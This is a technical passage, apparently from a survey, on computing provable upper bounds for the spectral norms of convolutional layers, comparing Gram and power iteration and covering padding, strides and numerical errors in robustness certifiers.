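Here d is the degree, half the kernel's width rounded down, so a 3 × 3 kernel has degree 1. Araujo and colleagues use S = 10, which gives 100 samples and, for this kernel size, a correction factor of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. For the running filter, the ten angles are multiples of 36° and the largest sampled value is 2.760. The corrected bound is 1.25 × 2.760 = 3.450, which is well above 2.828 but below 4.243. With S = 100, the grid contains the maximum and the factor is 1.02, so the bound falls to 2.886. The algorithm as printed, PolyGrid, leaves out the factor and can return a value slightly too small.

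### What happens with many channels

LipBound adds up the largest squared stretch of every output channel, although usually no single input can achieve all of these maxima at once. Different output channels may reach their maxima at different frequencies, or respond to different combinations of input channels at the same frequency. For example, a 1 × 1 layer that copies 64 channels unchanged has norm 1, but each output channel contributes 1 to the sum, so LipBound is √64 = 8.

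No single channel's norm can exceed the norm of the whole layer, so LipBound is at most √c_out times the smallest bound that holds for every image size. The tensor-norm bound is at most √(hw) times that bound. With 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, these factors are 8 and 3. In 2023, Delattre and colleagues judged LipBound precise only for kernels with one input or one output channel.

Layers with random weights also show the problem. The average of Σ_d |f_cd(ω)|² over all frequencies is the sum of the squared weights of channel c, so the maximum is at least that sum. LipBound is therefore at least the square root of the sum of all the kernel's squared weights. For a 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 kernel with standard normal weights, this minimum is about √36,864 = 192. Grishina and colleagues measured a norm of 49.35 and a tensor-norm bound of 51.51 for such a kernel.

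The table compares the bounds on kernels small enough to check by hand. The LipBound column assumes that the search finds the exact maximum.

| Layer | Largest norm at any image size | Reshaped kernel | Tensor norm | LipBound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running filter [1, 2, −1] | 2.828 | 4.243 | 4.243 | 2.828 |
| 3 × 3, a single one | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two-channel layer | 1.618 | 2 | 1.633 | 1.732 |
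| 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 example | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 × 1 copy of 64 channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

We can split J by input channel instead of output channel, which replaces √c_out with √c_in. This helps in a network's first layer. A 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 kernel with stride 1 has only three input channels, so the bound exceeds the true spectral norm by a factor of at most √3 ≈ 1.73, compared with at most 7 for the tensor-norm bound.

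### Sampling the whole frequency matrix

The loss from adding up channels is not inherent in sampling. For any fixed unit vectors a and b, the number aᵀG(ω)b is itself a trigonometric polynomial of the same degree d, so the correction factor applies to it. Since this holds for every a and b, it also holds for the norm of the whole matrix:

$$\max_{\omega}\|G(\omega)\|_2\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-2d/S}\;\max_{\text{grid}}\|G(\omega)\|_2 .$$

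Increasing S brings this bound as close as we like to the smallest one possible, and the choice of S does not depend on the image size. For a 3 × 3 kernel, S = 20 requires computing the norms of 400 small matrices and gives a bound at most 11% above the smallest possible. Computing the exact norm for a 224 × 224 image requires the norms of 50,176 matrices.

The most recent bound of this kind uses the fewest frequencies. *Muon-C* (Qing and Li, 2026) adapts the optimiser Muon, a method for updating a network's weights, to convolutional kernels. It samples G(ω) on a grid of h × w frequencies, as many as the kernel has positions. The matrices on this grid determine the kernel, so G at any other frequency is a weighted sum of them. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most (5/3)² = 25/9 ≈ 2.78, so the layer's norm is at most 2.78 times the largest norm on the grid.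 The paper states this factor as a guarantee that each update achieves at least 9/25 of the best possible progress under a limit on the layer's norm, compared with 1/3 for the flattened kernel.

For 3 × 3 kernels, this method's worst-case factor is thus slightly better than the tensor norm's factor of 3. The advantage grows with kernel size, with factors of about 3.96 versus 5 for 5 × 5 kernels and 4.85 versus 7 for 7 × 7. But the method multiplies by the full factor even when the grid already contains the maximum. For the 3 × 3 kernel of ones, the largest norm on the grid is 9 and the method's bound is 25, while the tensor-norm bound is exactly 9. The method therefore has a better worst-case guarantee, but the tensor norm remains the tighter bound in practice.

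Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, combine a coarse S × S grid with Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix G by G\*G and gives upper bounds on its norm. Their correction factor is (1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), where t counts the iterates and α = 2^t·d/S. The sampling theorem they rely on requires an α twice as large, because the polynomial they apply it to has degree 2^t·d. With the printed α, the bound can fail. For example, applying the filter [2/3, −1/3, 2/3] both vertically and horizontally gives a 3 × 3 kernel with norm 1 at all nine frequencies of a 3 × 3 grid. For t = 1, the printed factor gives a bound of √3 ≈ 1.73, but the layer's norm on a 4 × 4 image is 25/9 ≈ 2.78. On finer grids, doubling α changes the factor only slightly. With S = 224 and t = 5, the factor for a 3 × 3 kernel rises from 1.005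 to 1.011.

### Bounds from sums of weights

The sum of a filter's absolute weights, which gave the bound of 4 for the running filter, can be computed without evaluating any frequencies. It is exact if all the weights are positive. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) extends this bound to layers with one input or one output channel and adds a lower bound computed from the sums of the weights without absolute values. For the running filter, the lower bound is 2. For such layers, the upper bound is easier to compute than LipBound's but never tighter.

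Delattre and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a way to tighten such sums step by step. The matrix JᵀJ also represents a convolution, whose kernel is K convolved with itself. The norm of JᵀJ is the square of the norm of J. For the running filter, the new kernel is [−1, 0, 6, 0, −1]. Its absolute weights add up to 8, so a single step lowers the bound on the norm of J from 4 to √8 ≈ 2.828, the best possible value.

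With several channels, we add the absolute weights over all positions and one set of channels, and take the largest of these sums. Each further step convolves the latest kernel with itself and takes another square root. Whatever the weights, the result approaches the smallest bound that holds for all image sizes, because no weight of the new kernel can exceed its layer's norm. The sum is therefore at most that norm times the number of terms, and repeated square roots bring this factor towards 1. For a 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 kernel, six steps guarantee a result at most 24% too high. By then the kernel is 129 × 129 and contains 68 million weights, up from 36,864. Grishina and colleagues object to this growth in memory, since each step almost doubles the kernel's height and width.

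## Is the number the computer returns really an upper bound?

The reshaped-kernel and tensor-norm bounds require the exact norm of an array of weights, but most programs estimate that norm with power iteration, which approaches it from below. If the estimate is too low, √(hw) times the estimate may be smaller than the layer's true norm. Gram iteration avoids this problem because, in exact arithmetic, every number it produces is an upper bound. Rounding errors and programming mistakes can still make a certificate false.

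### Bounds that came out too low

In 2023, Delattre and colleagues computed the reshaped-kernel bound for each convolutional layer of a trained ResNet-18, using 50 rounds of power iteration. For a layer with a 512 × 256 × 1 × 1 kernel, they got 2.03, but the true norm is 2.05. Grishina and colleagues report a similar case from 2024 with a random 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 kernel and stride 4. After 150 rounds, the computed bound was 89.98, below the true norm of 90.12.

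In theory, the bound is exact for every 1 × 1 kernel and for the strided 3 × 3 kernel, because the filter's patches do not overlap at stride 4. If power iteration underestimates the bound, the result is therefore below the layer's true norm. Taking the smallest of the four norms increases this error for 1 × 1 kernels, because the program estimates the same number four times and keeps the lowest estimate.

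Where the bound is loose, as for the first layer of ResNet-18, a computed value slightly below the bound is still above the true norm. But we know the bound is loose there only because someone computed the true norm separately.

More rounds usually help. Grishina and colleagues used 100 rounds for the 1 × 1 layer and got 2.05. But no fixed number of rounds is always enough, because the speed of convergence depends on singular values that we do not know. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, also point out that the method may fail to converge if the starting vector is perpendicular to the most stretched direction. Consider the matrix

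$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has norm 2. If we start from (0, 1), every round returns the same vector and the estimate stays at 1. Checking whether the estimate has stopped changing would not reveal the error. A random start makes this exact case very unlikely, but a start close to (0, 1) can still give estimates near 1 for many rounds.

More rounds of the higher-order power method for the tensor norm do not help if the search has stopped at a local maximum. Suppose a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 kernel has only two non-zero weights, a 3 where all four indices are in the first position and a 1 where all four are in the second. Its tensor norm is 3, and so is the layer's norm. If the first entry of each starting vector is half the second, the first update produces a vector whose first entry is 3 × (1/2)³ = 0.375 times its second. This ratio falls to 0.28, 0.16 and 0.05 in the next three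 updates and continues towards zero, so the method settles at 1. Multiplying by √4 gives a supposed bound of 2, below the layer's norm of 3.

Several random starts make such a result less likely, but they do not prove that the best value found is the largest. An upper bound on the norm of any of the reshaped matrices is also an upper bound on the tensor norm, but using it means returning to the looser reshaped-kernel bound.

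### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues start from two facts. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm. And for any matrix G with conjugate transpose G\*, the spectral norm of G\*G is the square of the spectral norm of G. The product G\*G is called the Gram matrix of G. Gram iteration forms it repeatedly:

$$G^{(1)}=G,\qquad G^{(t+1)}=G^{(t)*}\,G^{(t)} .$$

Each step squares the spectral norm, so the norm of G^(t) is the norm of G raised to the power 2^(t−1). Bounding it by the Frobenius norm and taking the matching root gives

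$$\|G\|_2\;\le\;\|G^{(t)}\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}} .$$

The inequality holds for every t, so we can stop at any step and still have a valid bound. The method doesn't use a starting vector, so an unlucky choice of one can't affect the result.

To see how tight the bound is, let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of G. Each step squares them all, and the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values. Therefore

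$$\|G^{(t)}\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}}=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{\,2^t}\Big)^{1/2^t}.$$

The right-hand side is the Schatten norm of order 2^t, which raises every singular value to the power 2^t, adds the results, and takes the 2^t-th root. As t grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum and the bound falls towards σ₁. For the matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the first three bounds are √5, 17^(1/4) and 257^(1/8). The table compares them with power iteration from the starting vector (1, 1).

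| | First result | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram iteration | 2.236 | 2.031 | 2.001 | 2.000002 |
| Power iteration | 1.581 | 1.955 | 1.997 | 1.9998 |

Power iteration reduces its error by a factor of about 16 in each round, and this factor stays roughly the same. Gram iteration speeds up. When σ₁ is larger than all the others, the relative error of its bound is approximately

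$$\frac{1}{2^t}\sum_{i\ge2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\Big)^{2^t},$$

and each step squares every term in the sum. The number of correct digits therefore roughly doubles per step. Delattre and colleagues prove that the order of convergence is as close to 2, the order of quadratic convergence, as we like.

If the two largest singular values are equal, the error only halves at each step. The extreme case is a matrix whose singular values are all equal, such as a layer that copies 64 channels unchanged. Its norm is 1, but the first three Gram bounds are 8, 2.83 and 1.68. Power iteration would find the exact answer at once, because the layer stretches every direction equally. Even here, the Gram bound's error is limited, because a matrix with r non-zero singular values has a Schatten norm of at most r^(1/2^t) times σ₁. With 512 channels and t = 10, the bound is at most 0.6% too high, whatever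 the weights. Power iteration has no comparable guarantee that holds for every starting vector.

When σ₁ is well separated from the other singular values, the largest column of the last Gram matrix points almost exactly in the direction that G stretches most. Applying G to a unit vector in that direction gives a lower bound on the norm, so the true norm lies between this and the computed upper bound.

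### Keeping the numbers in range

Repeated squaring soon produces numbers that a computer cannot store. If the norm of G is 10, then G^(7) has norm 10⁶⁴, while the largest number in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the norm is 0.1, then G^(7) has norm 10⁻⁶⁴, which the computer stores as zero, so the program would return zero as an upper bound.

Delattre and colleagues therefore divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm before forming the next product. They keep a running total of the logarithms of these factors and use it to undo the scaling at the end, because the scaled number is not itself an upper bound on the spectral norm. In the example with singular values 2 and 1, we first divide by √5. The next Gram matrix then has diagonal entries 4/5 and 1/5 and Frobenius norm √17/5 ≈ 0.825. Multiplying by 5, the square of the factor, and taking the square root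 gives 2.031 again.

### From one matrix to a convolutional layer

With circular padding, the layer's norm is the largest norm among the n² frequency matrices G(ω). Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on all of them in parallel and keep the largest result. Since each result is at least the norm of its own matrix, the largest is at least the norm of the layer. For the first layer of ResNet-18, five steps gave 15.91, the same value as a full decomposition of every frequency matrix. With zero padding, proving that the result is an upper bound requires a further argument.

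If the layer has only one input channel or one output channel, every G(ω) is a single row or column, so its Frobenius norm equals its spectral norm and the first result is already exact. This applies to the running filter [1, 2, −1], whose frequency matrices are single numbers.

Power iteration needs only a way to apply the layer, but Gram iteration needs the frequency matrices themselves. On a 224 × 224 image, a 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 kernel has 224² = 50,176 frequency matrices with 4,096 complex entries each. Storing these 206 million entries takes about 1.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Conjugate symmetry lets us store only half of them, but doubling the image side still quadruples the memory.

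One remedy is to use the coarser n₀ × n₀ frequency grid described earlier and multiply the result by the correction factor 1/(1 − 2d/n₀). The 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues gives the factor as 2d/n₀ instead. For a 3 × 3 kernel (d = 1) and n₀ = 20, the correct factor raises the result by 11%, while the printed one divides it by ten.

We can also run Gram iteration on the reshaped kernel T. For the 64-channel kernel above, T is a 64 × 576 matrix, so TT\* is 64 × 64 for every image size and the computation needs very little memory. Multiplying the resulting bound on the norm of T by three gives a valid reshaped-kernel bound.

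Grishina and colleagues point out that Gram iteration also has to start again from the new matrix at every training step, whereas power iteration can reuse earlier work. This matters less for a certificate, which requires only one calculation after training.

### A test on random matrices

Delattre and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random 2000 × 1000 matrices with normally distributed entries. They computed the reference norms with a full singular value decomposition. The table gives the average ratio of the computed value to the reference, minus 1, so a negative number means the computed value was too low on average.

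| Method | Iterations | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | −3.3 × 10⁻² |
| Power iteration | 100 | −1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gram iteration | 10 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gram iteration | 11 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gram iteration | 12 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² |

Power iteration's estimates were too low on average at every stage, and after 100 iterations the standard deviation of the error was larger than the average error. Some runs matched the reference to numerical precision after 90 iterations, while others took up to 5,000. Even on a fixed matrix, results differed between runs because the starting vector was random. Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 iterations in every case and gave the same result each time.

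Counting iterations overstates Gram iteration's advantage, because each of its steps takes far more work. A Gram step multiplies two matrices, whereas a round of power iteration multiplies a matrix and its transpose by one vector each. For matrices of this size, twelve Gram steps take about 26 billion operations, as many as 3,250 rounds of power iteration. By this count, the two methods need similar amounts of work to reach full precision. In practice, Gram iteration has an advantage on graphics cards, which are especially efficient at multiplying matrices.

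Delattre and colleagues also report a large speed advantage, but some of their timings cannot be right. In a related test, they report 0.004 seconds for ten Gram steps on a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix. Those ten steps take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, thousands of times more than their graphics card can perform in that time. A program normally sends work to the card and continues without waiting for it to finish, so the timer may have stopped too early. The timing problem does not affect the errors in the table.

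### A guarantee from five rounds

The size of these errors matters for networks that rely on only a few rounds. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) rescales kernels by either the exact norm or a five-step estimate. Its Proposition 3 states that the rescaled layer has norm at most 1 in both cases. The proof assumes this holds "by construction", although the estimate can be too low.

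The formula adds 10⁻⁶ to the divisor as a safety margin, which covers an error of at most one part in a million. But on the random matrices above, the power iteration estimate was still 3.3% too low after ten rounds. Dividing by such an estimate leaves a norm of about 1.034, and twenty such layers could together stretch a change by a factor of 1.95 instead of 1. Trained kernels may behave better or worse than random matrices, so these figures only indicate the scale of the error.

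For its random filters, the paper uses two rounds from a new random start for each image in the batch and averages the estimates. It again claims that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. None of these estimates can exceed the true norm, so neither can their average. The largest estimate would be better, though still not an upper bound.

The argument for the whole network has a larger gap. The paper derives a constant of at most 2 for each block and then states that any stack of blocks also has a constant of at most 2. Multiplying the blocks' constants gives a bound of 4 for two blocks and 1,024 for ten. So the paper's certified radius, the margin divided by 4, does not follow for a network with several blocks, even if every norm is exact.

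### Rounding and programming errors

The proof that Gram iteration gives an upper bound assumes exact arithmetic, but ordinary programs use floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double. Once the Gram bound is within a rounding error of the true norm, the stored value may be below it. In exact arithmetic, power iteration cannot exceed the norm, yet Delattre and colleagues found that its results for 10 × 10 matrices were on average 0.0006 higher than the reference norm of 5.28. Rounding in the estimate or in the reference is the likely cause.

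Errors of this size rarely change a certificate, but an attacker can choose weights that make the errors much larger. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this on a certifier by Leino and colleagues, which combines the product bound with power iteration. They trained an ordinary network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. Halving the input of a ReLU halves its output, so the two changes cancel and the network is no more robust than before.

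A mistake in the step that rescales the vectors made the certifier's power iteration return norms that were far too low for layers with small weights. The certifier reported that 9,842 of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

A second mistake was in the step that compares the scores. When all the scores were equal, the program certified the prediction at any radius, although the margin was zero and the certified radius should have been zero too. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to search for an image that makes every score zero. This search succeeded on networks for three data sets.

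Developers can correct these two mistakes, but a third weakness comes from floating-point arithmetic itself. With extremely small weights, the certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of zero, which would certify every radius as safe. In single precision, for example, the square of any number below about 10⁻²³ is stored as zero, so a program that adds up squares may compute a length of zero for a non-zero vector. The same halving and doubling of weights exploits this weakness.

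### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets a written specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies a prediction at a given radius, no change to the input within that radius can alter the prediction. The program calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers and uses Gram iteration for the norms.

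Exact fractions need more and more digits as the matrices are multiplied. After each step, the program therefore divides by an upper bound r on the Frobenius norm and cuts every entry off after 16 decimal places. If M is the current matrix, M′ the shortened result and E the part that was cut off, then MᵀM/r = M′ + E. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

$$\|M\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\,r\,\big(\|M'\|_2+\|E\|_2\big)} .$$

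The program bounds the norm of E by its Frobenius norm and stores this bound with r. At the end, it works backwards through the steps, accounting for every cut, to get an upper bound on the norm of the original matrix.

Square roots also introduce error, because most of them are not fractions. The program uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess g for √x with the average of g and x/g. If the first guess is too high, every later one is at least √x. For √5, starting from 5, the next guesses are 3, 2.333 and 2.238, which approach √5 ≈ 2.236 from above.

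The proof still assumes three standard facts of linear algebra, which Tobler and colleagues entered in Dafny as axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration. They also acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. The theorem describes a network that computes in exact arithmetic, but the scores given to the certifier come from ordinary neural-network software, which rounds its results.

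In the 2025 tests, the stricter method certified almost as many images as the unverified program by Leino and colleagues. For a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of predictions at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. On CIFAR-10, 35.95% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.141, 0.22 percentage points less than with the unverified program. So power iteration can give nearly the right answer when nobody has manipulated the weights. Calculating the norms took 20 minutes for a network trained on pictures of clothing and several hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each prediction afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

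The certifier accepts only fully connected layers with ReLU and without biases. We could write a convolution as its full Jacobian, but for a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 grid, that matrix has 4.3 billion entries, compared with about 1.6 million in the largest matrix in the CIFAR-10 network. The frequency matrices are much smaller, but using them would require sines and cosines, which are generally irrational, so the proof would also have to bound the error in approximating each one.

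## Do the bounds survive zero padding and strides?

Most deployed networks pad with zeros, and many layers move the filter by more than one pixel at a time. The proofs so far assume a stride of 1, but the reshaped-kernel and tensor-norm bounds still hold with zero padding and larger strides. The Fourier method gives the exact norm of a layer that wraps around the image's edges, but that norm can be too low for a layer with zero padding.

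### A zero-padded image inside a larger circular one

Let J₀ be the Jacobian of a layer with zero padding and stride 1. Yi proved in 2020 that, for every image size,

$$\|J_0\|_2\;\le\;\sup_{\omega}\|G(\omega)\|_2 ,$$

where the supremum runs over all frequencies, on the grid or off it.

To prove the bound, we place the n × n image in the corner of a larger N × N grid, fill the rest with zeros and apply the circular layer to the whole grid. If the strip of zeros is wide enough, patches at one edge of the image don't wrap around to the opposite edge, so the circular layer computes the same outputs as the zero-padded layer at the original image's positions. J₀ is therefore the circular Jacobian for size N with some rows and columns removed, so its norm cannot be larger. The circular norm for size N is the largest ‖G(ω)‖₂ on the N-point frequency grid, which is at most the supremum over all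 frequencies.

Yi's own proof uses a continuous range of frequencies. For unit vectors u and v, Yi writes uᵀJ₀v as an average of û(ω)ᵀG(ω)v̂(ω) over all ω, where û and v̂ are the Fourier transforms of u and v. Because u and v have length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by the supremum of ‖G(ω)‖₂. Grishina and colleagues extend the proof to any number of spatial dimensions.

We already know that ‖G(ω)‖₂ never exceeds the reshaped-kernel bound or the tensor-norm bound at any frequency, so both also hold for zero padding at every image size. The same is true of LipBound and the bounds from sampled frequencies with a valid correction factor. Yi adds another such bound, the sum of the spectral norms of the kernel's hw blocks K_{:,:,k,l}. It holds because each block enters G(ω) multiplied by a phase of absolute value 1. For the running filter [1, 2, −1] it gives 4, the sum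 of the absolute weights. In Yi's tests, computing it took less than a tenth of the time of the bound from R and S, but it was looser for every layer in the main comparison.

The lemma does not cover padding that repeats the edge pixels instead of adding zeros. With this padding, a filter that shifts a row by one place outputs the first number twice. A change in that number then produces an output change √2 times as large in Euclidean norm, although |G(ω)| is 1 at every frequency.

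### Where the circular norm is too low

With zero padding, the running filter's matrix has 2 on the diagonal, 1 just to the left of it and −1 just to the right. We can write it as J₀ = 2I + S, where Sᵀ = −S. Then J₀ᵀJ₀ = 4I − S². The eigenvalues of S are 2i·cos(πj/(n + 1)) for j = 1, …, n, so the largest singular value is

$$\|J_0\|_2=\sqrt{4+4\cos^2\frac{\pi}{n+1}} .$$

On a row of six numbers, this gives 2.692, while the circular norm is √7 ≈ 2.646. On five numbers the order is reversed.

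| Row length n | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular padding | 2.828 | 2.760 | 2.646 | 2.793 | 2.828 | 2.807 | 2.760 |
| Zero padding | 2.573 | 2.646 | 2.692 | 2.723 | 2.744 | 2.760 | 2.772 |

The circular norm is too low at n = 6 and n = 10, where the grid misses the filter's peak frequency of 90° by the widest margin. For ten such layers on rows of six numbers, the product of the circular norms would be too low by a factor of 1.19.

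The error can be much larger on small images. If we apply the filter [2/3, −1/3, 2/3] both vertically and horizontally to a 3 × 3 image, the spectral norm is 1 with circular padding and 1.63 with zero padding.

Unlike the circular norm, the zero-padded norm never falls as the image grows, because the matrix for a small image is part of the matrix for a larger one. The norm approaches the supremum of ‖G(ω)‖₂, which is 2.828 for the running filter. As with circular padding, the supremum is therefore the smallest bound that holds for all image sizes.

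### Correcting the circular norm

The embedding proof also suggests a simple correction. Suppose the filter is 2p + 1 pixels wide and the layer adds p zeros on each side, so that the output is as large as the input. A grid of side N = n + p is large enough, because the grid wraps around and a single strip of p zeros separates each pair of opposite edges. The circular norm for size n + p is therefore a proven upper bound on the zero-padded norm for size n. For the running filter on six numbers, the bound is the circular norm for seven, 2.793. On five numbers, the circular norm for six happens to equal the exact zero-padded norm, 2.646.

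For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image, this means computing the norms of 33² = 1,089 frequency matrices instead of 32² = 1,024. If a layer adds no padding, N = n is enough, because its outputs are the circular outputs whose patches do not wrap around.

Delattre and colleagues (2024) keep the n-point grid and multiply by a correction factor. Their theorem for zero padding has the same form as their theorem for coarse grids, with S = n, and its printed α is again half of what the sampling theorem requires. If we know the exact circular norm ‖J‖₂, the sampling theorem gives a simpler version:

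$$\|J_0\|_2\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-2d/n}\,\|J\|_2 ,$$

where d is half the kernel's width, rounded down. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the factor adds 0.9% at n = 224 and 6.7% at n = 32. At n = 7, the image size in the last layers of a standard ResNet-18, it adds 40%.

The version with Gram iteration also limits the number of iterations, because α has to stay below 1. With a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image, the corrected α allows only t ≤ 3. The 2024 paper reports an experiment at this size with six iterations, which puts even the printed α above 1, so it is unclear how the corrected values in its comparison were calculated.

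These results limit how much the zero-padded norm can exceed the circular one. Yi measured the difference for random filters with eight input and eight output channels, averaging over 100 draws. The table gives the error in the largest singular value when the circular norm is used in place of the zero-padded norm.

| Image | 3 × 3 filter | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 5.6% | 16.1% | 31.4% | 51.9% |
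| 20 × 20 | not reported | 4.3% | 8.4% | 13.7% |

These are absolute errors, so they do not show which norm was larger. The error is greater for larger filters and smaller images, as we would expect, because a larger share of the outputs then depends on the padding. Yi's approximation adjusts the circular singular values by interpolation and reduces the 51.9% error to 11.3%, but the result can be too low as well as too high, so it cannot support a certificate.

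Yi also proved that the average difference between the circular and the zero-padded singular values shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, but warned that the largest singular value might behave much worse than the average. The lemma rules this out for large images because both norms approach the same supremum, so the difference between them goes to zero.

### Gram iteration with zero padding

Delattre and colleagues also adapt Gram iteration to layers with zero padding. Their method, described earlier, repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself and adds up absolute weights.

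Their proof assumes that J₀ᵀJ₀ is again the matrix of a convolution, which is not quite true at the edges. For the running filter on six numbers, the convolved kernel [−1, 0, 6, 0, −1] would put 6 everywhere on the diagonal of J₀ᵀJ₀, but the first and last entries are 5, because the outputs that would supply the missing 1 lie outside the image. The bound is still valid. The sum of absolute weights bounds the norm of the repeated product at every frequency, so its root bounds the supremum of ‖G(ω)‖₂ and, by Yi's lemma, the norm of J₀.

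The algorithm never uses n, so it converges to the supremum, not to the zero-padded norm as the paper states. For the running filter on six numbers, the supremum is 5% above the zero-padded norm.

In the 2024 experiment, Delattre and colleagues compared several methods on random 3 × 3 kernels with up to 32 channels, using a full decomposition of J₀ for 32 × 32 images as the reference. Six steps of the zero-padding method gave the most accurate results with little computation. Convolutional power iteration stayed below the true norm even after 100 rounds.

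### A strided layer as a layer with more channels

With stride s, the layer computes only every s-th output in each direction. Its matrix is the stride-1 matrix with most of the rows removed, so its norm cannot be larger. Every upper bound for stride 1 therefore also holds for stride s, but it may be needlessly loose.

By how much can the norm fall? With circular padding and n divisible by s, the stride-1 outputs split into s² interleaved sets, and each set is the output of the strided layer for a shifted image. If J_s is the strided Jacobian, the squared length of the stride-1 output is at most s²·‖J_s‖₂² times that of the input. It follows that

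$$\frac{\|J\|_2}{s}\;\le\;\|J_s\|_2\;\le\;\|J\|_2 .$$

To get a tighter bound, Grishina and colleagues turn the strided layer into an ordinary one. Take the running filter with stride 2. Output r is

$$y_r=x_{2r}+2x_{2r+1}-x_{2r+2}.$$

We can put the numbers at even positions in one channel, e_r = x_{2r}, and those at odd positions in another, o_r = x_{2r+1}. The output becomes y_r = e_r + 2o_r − e_{r+1}, a convolution with stride 1, two input channels and a filter of width 2. Sorting the numbers into channels does not change the input's Euclidean length, so both layers have the same norm. The frequency matrix of the new layer is the row (1 − e^{iω}, 2), whose norm reaches its maximum of √8 ≈ 2.828 at ω = 180°. For this filter, a stride of 2 does not lower the largest possible norm.

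An image splits in the same way into s² smaller images, one for each pair of remainders when we divide the row and column numbers by s. The rearranged kernel Q has size c_out × s²c_in × ⌈h/s⌉ × ⌈w/s⌉, where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. The weight K_{c,d,a,b} moves to patch position (⌊a/s⌋, ⌊b/s⌋), with ⌊·⌋ for rounding down, in the channel for input channel d and the remainders of a and b. Zeros fill any places left over. The tensor-norm bound for Q is then

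$$\|J_s\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\left\lceil\frac hs\right\rceil\left\lceil\frac ws\right\rceil}\;\|Q\|_\sigma .$$

The reshaped-kernel bound also applies to Q. For the running filter with stride 2, both give 3.236, compared with 4.243 if we ignore the stride.

If the stride is at least as large as the filter, the patches do not overlap. Q then has a 1 × 1 patch, the square root is 1 and both bounds are exact. The layer's norm equals that of the flattened kernel T, a shortcut that underestimates the norm of other layers. The running filter with stride 3 has norm √6 ≈ 2.449.

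### Strided layers in a trained network

Grishina and colleagues tested the bound in 2024 on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. All the layers in the table have stride 2.

| Kernel | True norm | Reshaped-kernel bound, ignoring stride | Tensor-norm bound, using stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 | 8.20 | 28.89 | 14.91 |
| 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 | 2.80 | 6.01 | 3.16 |
| 256 × 128 × 3 × 3 | 3.95 | 8.45 | 4.32 |
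| 512 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 5.53 | 11.00 | 5.99 |

For the first layer, the bound that ignores the stride is 3.5 times the true norm. The layer's stride almost halves the circular norm, which was 15.92 with stride 1. This is close to the largest reduction possible.

Most of the improvement from 28.89 to 14.91 comes from using the stride, and the rest comes from the tensor norm. The best reshaped matrix for this layer was T, with norm 28.89/7 ≈ 4.13. Rearranging the kernel only reorders the columns of T and adds columns of zeros, which leaves its norm unchanged, but the factor in front falls from 7 to √(4 × 4) = 4. The reshaped-kernel bound with the stride is therefore at most 16.51.

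The lower bounds from the earlier section can fail for strided layers. The matrix U gave a lower bound of 11.04 for this layer, which is above the true strided norm of 8.20. U contains the weights of all 49 outputs that use a given input pixel, but a layer with stride 2 computes only about a quarter of them, so we have to recompute such lower bounds from Q.

### Where the strided bound is loose

Rounding up in the formula can make the bound much looser. Grishina and colleagues measured this on random kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels. The third column shows how much of the rearranged kernel is added zeros.

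| Filter | Stride | Added zeros | True norm | Tensor-norm bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 44% | 38.14 | 46.72 | 1.23 |
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 31% | 60.90 | 72.69 | 1.19 |
| 7 × 7 | 2 | 23% | 86.51 | 100.30 | 1.16 |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 44% | 31.93 | 31.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 5 | 4 | 61% | 50.94 | 79.09 | 1.55 |
| 7 × 7 | 4 | 23% | 70.67 | 79.13 | 1.12 |

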